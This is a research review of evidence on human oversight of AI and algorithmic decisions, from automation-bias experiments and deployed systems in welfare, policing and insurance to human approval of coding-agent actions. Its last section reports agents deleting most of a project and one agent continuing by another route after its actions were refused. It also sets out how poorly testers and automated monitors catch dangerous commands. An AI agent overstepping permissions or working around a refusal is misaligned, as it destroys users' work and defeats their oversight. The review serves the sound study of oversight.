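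The two results are consistent if what matters is how long checking takes. A reviewer can verify a line drawn through a maze in seconds, but verifying an argument that a loan applicant is risky takes about as long as making it. A busy reviewer will therefore be tempted to treat the mere presence of an argument as a sign of quality.

The meta-analyses are similarly mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference on average, but in the 2026 data they found that people's improvement over working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. That can happen if explanations persuade people to follow a good AI more often without helping them catch its errors.

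In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked without AI, and others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no AI and by 7 points compared with the diagnosis alone.

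Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses support this only weakly. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% to 30.6% when it came with little or no explanation. Part of the gain also came from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% without). In the cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

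The list of five diagnoses protected people least from errors. Radiologists adopted a wrong first entry in 63% to 80% of cases. The list appears to have made the top entry more convincing, even though considering alternatives is good clinical practice and would be expected to keep doctors open-minded.

Explanations may help reviewers more if the reviewers also learn whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants this feedback in any experimental condition. When participants got explanations but no feedback, human–AI pairs did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the pairs tended to do better than either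 alone (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty interval includes zero.

If Berger and colleagues are right, reviewers' poor average performance partly reflects how the experiments were designed. The typical participant saw 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned which answers were correct. But this evidence comes from comparing different studies, none of which varied feedback alone, and the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks. Access to feedback also varies by job. A radiologist can learn what the biopsy showed, but a recruiter seldom gets comparable feedback on rejected applicants.

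### Judging first and seeing the AI second

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's can't simply copy it. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs of this kind, which force people to think before they accept advice, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that participants liked the most effective designs least.

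Schlicker and colleagues compared judging before seeing the AI's advice with judging after seeing it, and found no benefit from judging first. In the block where the AI was always wrong, people who judged first ended with 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, the standard error of this difference is about 7 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that judging first does harm. But the result is hard to reconcile with the theory that judging first helps, because these participants had already reached better answers of their own and abandoned them often enough to end close to chance.

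Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's are no longer tempted to skip the work, but they still have to decide which answer to believe when the two differ. A reviewer who trusts an AI that is supposedly 96% accurate will still defer to it. The heart sounds were also difficult to judge. Judging first might help more where reviewers have good reason to be confident in their own answers, such as when checking whether a CV mentions a required licence.

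The first answers are also useful when they don't change anyone's mind. They can be used to measure the reviewers' error rate without AI, and a sudden rise in disagreements with the AI can show that the system has changed. Collecting them takes time because the reviewer must do the whole task for every case, so an employer could ask for them in only a random sample of files.

### Training and warnings

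These experiments provide little evidence for or against training, the remedy organisations turn to most readily. Physicians in the Pakistan trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

A more promising approach is to tell reviewers which outputs may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. They worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and each recommendation came with a traffic light and a numerical rating derived from three language models of different families. Physicians who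 saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

This is one of the few remedies with a randomised result in its favour, but the general accuracy figure and the traffic light were shown together, so either could be responsible. The general figure could easily mislead reviewers if the system has deteriorated, as the 96% figure may have done in the heart-sound experiment. The traffic light's main advantage is that it gives the reviewer evidence from outside the system under review, but the quality of that evidence depends on whether the other models detect the error. They can probably detect a mistake that researchers insert into ChatGPT's answer more easily than one of ChatGPT's own, because models with similar training data can make the same mistakes. If all three models get a case wrong, the physician sees a green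 light beside a wrong recommendation.

Older research is less encouraging. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well human-AI pairs performed. A system that can't detect why it is wrong will often be confident in its wrong answer.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from actual patients in Sweden's MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the country's breast-screening programme either to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. According to Sánchez's summary of the completed trial, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload was 44% lower.

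A programme can find more cancers by calling back more women, or by finding harmless tumours while still missing dangerous ones. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so finding the extra cancers did not noticeably increase false alarms. Interval cancers, which surface between two rounds of screening, are a good measure of what the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

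In MASAI, the software was used mainly to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. It scored every examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If about a tenth of examinations get the top score, each woman's examination is read 1.1 times on average instead of twice, which explains nearly all of the reduction in reading workload. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. Radiologists could check a mark by looking at that part of the breast, which is far quicker than checking an argument.

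A human reader still looked at every mammogram, rather than a summary of it, even when the score was low. A high score brought in a second reader. In hiring, a similar arrangement would have one recruiter read every application and two read the borderline ones, which would save much less time than reading only those above the cut-off.

MASAI measured how well radiologists and AI screen together, but not how often the radiologists correct the AI. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so its results can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software or the reverse. It also tested a single system in one country, and its published analyses don't cover overdiagnosis (the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Even so, interval cancers are a far better measure of results for patients than most studies use. *Human-AI Collaboration in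 Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of results for patients.

AI support doesn't always help breast radiologists. In the laboratory study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support reduced sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. The test set contained far more cancers than a screening programme does. Readers become more willing to flag a case as suspicious when cancers are common, and the AI may have counteracted this tendency. The same kind of software can therefore lead readers to find more cancers or fewer, depending on the mix of cases and how they use it.

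### Losing the skill to review

All of these experiments tested people who had learned their job largely without AI. Reviewers who work with AI every day might get worse at the task itself. This would gradually weaken review as a safeguard, because the people who improve on an AI's output are usually those who are better than it at the task.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, software that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had got used to such software performed without it. According to Sánchez, they compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648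 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced, but their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Sánchez rightly regards this as an early signal, not proof. The study did not assign endoscopists or periods at random, so a seasonal effect, a different mix of patients or some other change at the centres could explain the drop. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for known differences, but unknown differences could still account for it. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill. Three months seems a short time for an experienced endoscopist to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, a habit that could disappear after a few weeks without it.

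Whether people do worse without the AI because of habit or lost skill matters a lot to an employer or a hospital, since a habit is easier to correct, but it makes little difference to patients examined on a day when the software is down. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging before seeing the AI's output might preserve diagnostic skill, even though it did not improve accuracy in their experiment. Sánchez proposes regular checks of how well clinicians perform without assistance, but says the idea still needs testing. Such checks would at least reveal a decline, provided they start before the AI is introduced so that later results can be compared with earlier ones.

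## What records of deployed systems show about human review

Unlike the participants in these experiments, staff in a job centre, a police station or an insurance company often have a backlog, and a supervisor who may object when they disagree with the AI. Records from such workplaces show how people review AI output under these pressures. They seldom give the detection rate, but some contain enough information to narrow the range it could fall in.

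### Reviewers who almost never disagree

A low override rate may simply mean a good system, but it does limit how many errors the reviewers can have caught. Suppose they override a share *r* of all outputs. Even if every override corrects an error, the detection rate *d* is at most *r* divided by *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong:

***d* ≤ *r* / *e***

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Highest possible detection rate with 1% overrides | With 5% overrides |
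|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% |

From 2014, clerks in Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help a person could apply for. Part of the data came from an interview with fixed answers, in which clerks had to choose from 22 options to record a person's main obstacle to finding work, according to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. HIIG reports that 2% of the unemployed ended up in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Clerks could accept or refuse the software's result, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they overrode just under 1 in 100.

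The profiles are very unlikely to have been right 99% of the time, which would have left the clerks little to correct. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the profiling failed basic methodological standards. The profiling data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. These findings don't give an error rate, but if at least one profile in ten was wrong, the clerks corrected at most a tenth of the errors.

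AlgorithmWatch also reports why the Polish clerks agreed with the software so often. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The ministry described the software as advisory, but it also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, and overrides made decisions less uniform. The government eventually scrapped the system.

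The Spanish record is harder to interpret. Police there use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the score determines the woman's protection, which ranges from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says officers can raise the score by hand if they see a higher risk, but cites a 2014 study that found they kept the system's score in 95% of cases.

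Officers may only raise VioGén's risk scores, so the override rate limits how many women with underestimated risk they could have identified. If VioGén underestimated the risk in 10% of cases, officers caught at most half of them. If the figure was 3%, they could have caught them all. The override rate is therefore consistent with careful officers and a good formula, but also with officers who hardly looked at the scores.

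*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, takes the less charitable view that officers delegate their judgement to the system. It takes the 95% figure from the 2014 study. At one point it also restates 95% of cases as 95% of police officers, which is a different claim because a few sceptical officers could have made most of the changes. Its other evidence is a suggestion in the literature that officers question the score less when their workload rises. If confirmed, this would support the audit's view, because the formula's accuracy doesn't depend on how busy the police are.

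The Spanish interior ministry could settle much of this by publishing how often men attacked again when officers raised the score, and how often they did in similar cases when officers kept it. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit. Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, which never took place. Eticas also points out that most studies of VioGén involved people who had helped develop it.

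The New York Times also reported a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed. In 55 cases, VioGén had rated the risk negligible or low. These figures don't show how often the score or the officers were wrong, because if most women who report violence receive a low score, many of the killings will occur in that group even if each woman's risk is low.

### Reviewers without time

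Time records can show that reviewers spent too little time on a case to examine it, which override rates can't. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. When the two don't match Cigna's list, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. Becker's *Lawsuits pile up against Cigna over alleged mass claim denials* recounts ProPublica's finding that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

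Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Nobody can open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are accurate, the doctors did not review the claims individually, regardless of how good PxDx is.

The denials may still have been correct. If a plan covers a blood test only for certain diagnoses, software can compare two codes more reliably than a tired doctor. A doctor would be useful where someone had entered the wrong code or the patient had an unusual reason for needing the test, but nobody can recognise those cases without opening the file. Review times therefore show that a safeguard was missing, but not how many people needed it.

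Cigna rejects this account. In Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, the company says PxDx automatically pays correctly coded claims for routine, low-cost screenings and frees its doctors for more complex reviews. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna does not give a different figure for the time per denial in either reply.

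Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that state law requires individual review. The judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of them lacked standing to claim that its PxDx system had denied their treatment, so they dropped out of that dispute, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients can hardly know which process produced a denial, so they may struggle even to choose the right decision to challenge.

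The case continues with two other named plaintiffs. Cigna has given them nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that members of Cigna plans asked a California federal court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million people. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's review was lawful.

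### Reviewers under pressure to agree

The allegations against UnitedHealth, another American insurer, concern reviewers' incentives more than their time. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for patients who move from hospital to a nursing facility. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long each patient will stay by comparing them with past patients. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage.

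*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Suppose the target applied to an employee's average, and the tool projected 20 days for each of 100 patients. The employee could then exceed the projections by 20 days in total, which one patient with a serious complication could use up. Staff under such a target would have formal authority to disagree with the projections but would risk discipline for doing so.

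UnitedHealth disputes that the nH Predict tool decides anything. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care, but only the doctors, who number about 122, can deny it. It says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict.

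Even on this account, nH Predict can affect when a patient faces a possible denial of coverage, whether or not the doctor who decides sees its prediction. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care, although the coordinator makes the final choice. At a review, the coordinator may refer the patient to a doctor, who can deny further coverage. Whether the tool's influence harms patients depends on how carefully the doctors decide, which the lawsuit has not yet established.

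Most of the original claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is about whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and doctors involved, as well as records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict. The magistrate judge expressly left open whether the company used the tool to make coverage decisions.

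The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because the company introduced both together, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed. The often-quoted "90% error rate" is also a poor measure of the tool, because it counts only denials that patients appealed.

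The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 1 September, let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October. The only later ruling in Georgetown Law's list of filings is another scheduling order, from 18 September. The 1% target is still an allegation, but the documents on pay and discipline may eventually show whether it existed and what happened to people who missed it.

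### Governments that took the reviewer out

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. The system, which used no machine learning, took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat them as having earned and concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and would calculate a debt. Before Robodebt, an officer would normally have investigated the discrepancy, if necessary by asking the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from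 years earlier. This was cheap to run, and the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which could compel testimony and documents, reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. These findings are far better evidence than an override rate, because the court and the commission established that the method was wrong and who had known about the problem.

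Putting the officers back would not necessarily have been enough, because an officer told to accept the averages would have raised the same debts. To prevent them, an officer would have needed independent evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight. People outside the agency did notice the fault. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other recipients could not learn from them.

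Michigan's MiDAS system allows a rough comparison between decisions made with and without a human. From October 2013, it searched unemployment claims for signs of fraud, partly by spreading earnings evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. People then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

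The state's unemployment agency later re-examined the fraud findings made up to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Human involvement may have protected many people, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and staff may have received the clearer ones. The figures also leave out anyone whom staff cleared before a finding of fraud, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors that staff caught. Even so, staff took part in nearly 10,000 wrong findings, and an organisation that recorded only whether a person was involved would have counted all of them as safeguarded.

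### Face matches and the witness who confirms them

A second check can also fail because it depends on the first. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Face recognition software had linked a poor image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of him. The police then showed six photographs, including his, to a security contractor for the shop, who picked Williams. She had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video.

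Formally, a detective and a witness had both confirmed the match. But if the software returns an innocent person, that person is likely to look like the thief, and the witness will be tempted to choose them because of that resemblance.

The effect can be large, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that half of the software's matches are the real culprit, and that witnesses pick the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If they would pick a randomly chosen innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)). If they would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it rises to 55% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5)). A detective who mistakes the second situation for the first will feel far too certain that the suspect is guilty. This error arises whenever a line-up follows a search for similar faces.

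Better confirmation would come from evidence unrelated to appearance, such as a phone record or an alibi. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face match, and found that officers had often skipped such basic checks. A 2024 settlement with Williams bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based solely on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

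These cases prove that human confirmation can fail completely, but they don't establish how often it does. Nobody knows how many face matches police forces acted on, how many wrong ones officers discarded, or how many innocent people accepted a plea bargain without learning that software had picked them out. The eight cases that came to light could be a small part of the total.

### Child-welfare workers who noticed bad scores

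Human review worked considerably better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report that a child may be at risk, a county worker decides whether to investigate. Since August 2016, the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. The county investigates the reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

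For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some wrong data, so workers saw miscalculated scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova treated this as a natural experiment, with the wrong scores serving much like planted errors. They recalculated the scores and compared the correct ones with what the workers had seen and decided. The workers did use the tool, and their decisions moved closer to its scores after it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

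The workers did not know about the fault, but they could still notice that a score didn't fit because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves. A reviewer needs this kind of independent evidence, and Polish clerks had much less of it. However, the study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. It therefore shows that workers resisted a malfunction, but not that they noticed when the tool was working properly and still scored a child wrongly.

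Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues then examined four years of decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They estimated that if the county had followed the scores alone, the gap between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%, compared with 9% under the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits, for example by discounting a high score when the allegation was minor.

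A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Workers could have reduced it by leaving some Black children in danger or by investigating more white families without good reason. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear, and accuracy is hard to measure here because the outcome, removal from home, is itself a decision by the same agency. The comparison with the tool alone is also hypothetical, since the county never used the tool without workers. Still, the two studies together are good evidence that people who know their job and have their own information can do more than approve a score.

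*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) offers an explanation that fits Allegheny well. When an AI system produces a narrow result such as a risk score, the reviewer does not have to check its workings, but adds context the system lacks and decides whether the result makes sense in the wider situation. A narrow output may make review possible, but it doesn't guarantee it, since VioGén and the Polish profiling also produced narrow results and staff there rarely departed from them.

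Relins and Birks are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI, such as a language model that summarises intelligence for the police. They argue that an officer can verify the model's analysis only by redoing the work it was supposed to save. They therefore want police forces to pause operational use until there is adequate evidence. Their argument is strongest for omissions, since an officer can find what a summary left out only by reading the original. It is weaker for statements the officer can quickly look up, such as a quotation from a witness. The paper offers no records of deployed systems, so it leaves open how well officers review such summaries in practice.

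### Judges who override often

American judges also depart from risk scores frequently. Virginia gives judges a score for a convicted person's risk of reoffending, which they may consider in sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

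Part of the reason was that judges systematically overrode the tool's scores for young people. The tool gives young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges were lenient towards them anyway. If the only aim is to predict reoffending, the judges made errors. However, courts have long given young people milder sentences because they consider them less culpable. On this view, the judges were correcting for a score that measured only the risk of reoffending, which is one of several things a sentence should reflect. An analyst who counted their leniency as a failure to use the tool properly would be assuming that this risk should outweigh youth in sentencing, which is a question about justice.

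Judges' overrides in Kentucky are harder to defend than the overrides in Allegheny, because they widened a racial gap instead of reducing one. In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could still demand money if they gave a reason. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants with the same scores.

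Court records don't include everything a judge knows. A defendant's manner or a detail in the police report might explain some of the difference between defendants who look alike in the data, but such factors would have to differ consistently by race to explain the whole pattern. The Kentucky data don't record what each judge was thinking, but they show that the burden of the overrides fell unevenly by race, which an overall override rate would have hidden.

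### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Elish, names this pattern after the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the technological system and the organisation behind it.

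In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one, so the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to spend hours alone watching a system that usually needed no help, a task Bainbridge had called impossible decades earlier.

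Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had some control over the outcome. A television programme was playing on her phone, and federal crash investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision. They also criticised Uber, which had much more control than she did, for inadequate safety procedures and for failing to address the complacency that such a job predictably causes.

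Reviewers of AI decisions can end up in the same position, but fear of blame can also push them to agree with the system. A Polish clerk who overrode a profile took personal responsibility for the result, while one who accepted it could blame the software. In Spain, Eticas considers it unclear who is responsible for the level of protection a woman receives. If a man attacks a woman whom the VioGén system rated low-risk, the police can say that the officer could have raised the score, and the officer can say that the system recommended the low rating.

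## Human approval of actions by AI agents

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. If the employer's recruiter asks an agent to clear out last year's applications, it might search the company's folders, move files, delete some of them and email the applicants. Before taking an action that could do damage, the agent shows the recruiter a permission prompt, a request to approve that one action. The recruiter has to judge the action before it happens, though the employer may call this human review.

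Most of the evidence on permission prompts comes from programmers, who use coding agents to write software and run commands on their computers.

### Why an action is harder to judge than an output

A permission prompt usually shows a command but not its effect, whereas a recruiter who doubts a ranking can check it against the application. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. One example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Prompts with too little information contributed to 31 of the reports.

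A session can also produce hundreds of approval prompts. At 20 seconds each, 300 prompts would take 100 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand. Many people therefore let the agent act without asking. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports. One user turned off delete protection so an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

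Harm can also build up over several steps that each look harmless. The recruiter's agent might copy the applications to a temporary folder, delete the originals and, half an hour later, empty all temporary folders to free up space. The recruiter has to remember the first step to see the problem with the last. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current interfaces do not support this. The person must keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and its current state while trying to do their own work.

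A problem discovered late may be impossible to fix. Zhong and colleagues classed 40% of the cases with a known outcome as at least partly unrecoverable. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report serious damage than a file they quickly restored.

### Approval rates for prompts and plans

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

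The 3% refusal rate, like any low override rate, may only mean that there was little to refuse. Users' settings are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version have a standing rule that allows almost any command.

People seem to rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in, which works only if they notice a problem before it does damage.

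Users may scrutinize plans more closely because there are fewer of them, they are written in ordinary language, and they concern something the user has an opinion about. But users can also reject a plan because it lacks detail or because they have changed their minds, so the 39% isn't a detection rate.

### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

To measure a detection rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which a model decides whether an action may go ahead:

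| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. Habit or fatigue could explain the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the later group may have been less careful from the start.

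Anthropic sells the product, designed the test and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so they may have checked commands less carefully than a developer who could lose a year's work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command. With 1,053 answers, the average is fairly precise, between about 12% and 16%, but one answer each can't show whether a few testers would catch nearly every dangerous command and the rest would catch none. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the automated check than the ambiguous cases in real use.

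None of this seems likely to reverse the result. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only 54% of them.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is much weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. The percentages also depend on what the monitoring flags. If it flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm will be smaller even if auto mode prevents no harm.

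### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How carefully developers review the finished code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they review the commands an agent runs along the way, some of which leave no trace in the code.

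Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives employers little reason to expect that a warning email would make developers much more careful, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

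These are self-reports from volunteers, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be sensible. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%), so people seem to take some account of the risk.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described reading nothing when a delivery was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a preference, because they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. A tool that learns from such approvals would keep allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired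 or rushed.

Even a refusal may not have the effect the user wanted. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

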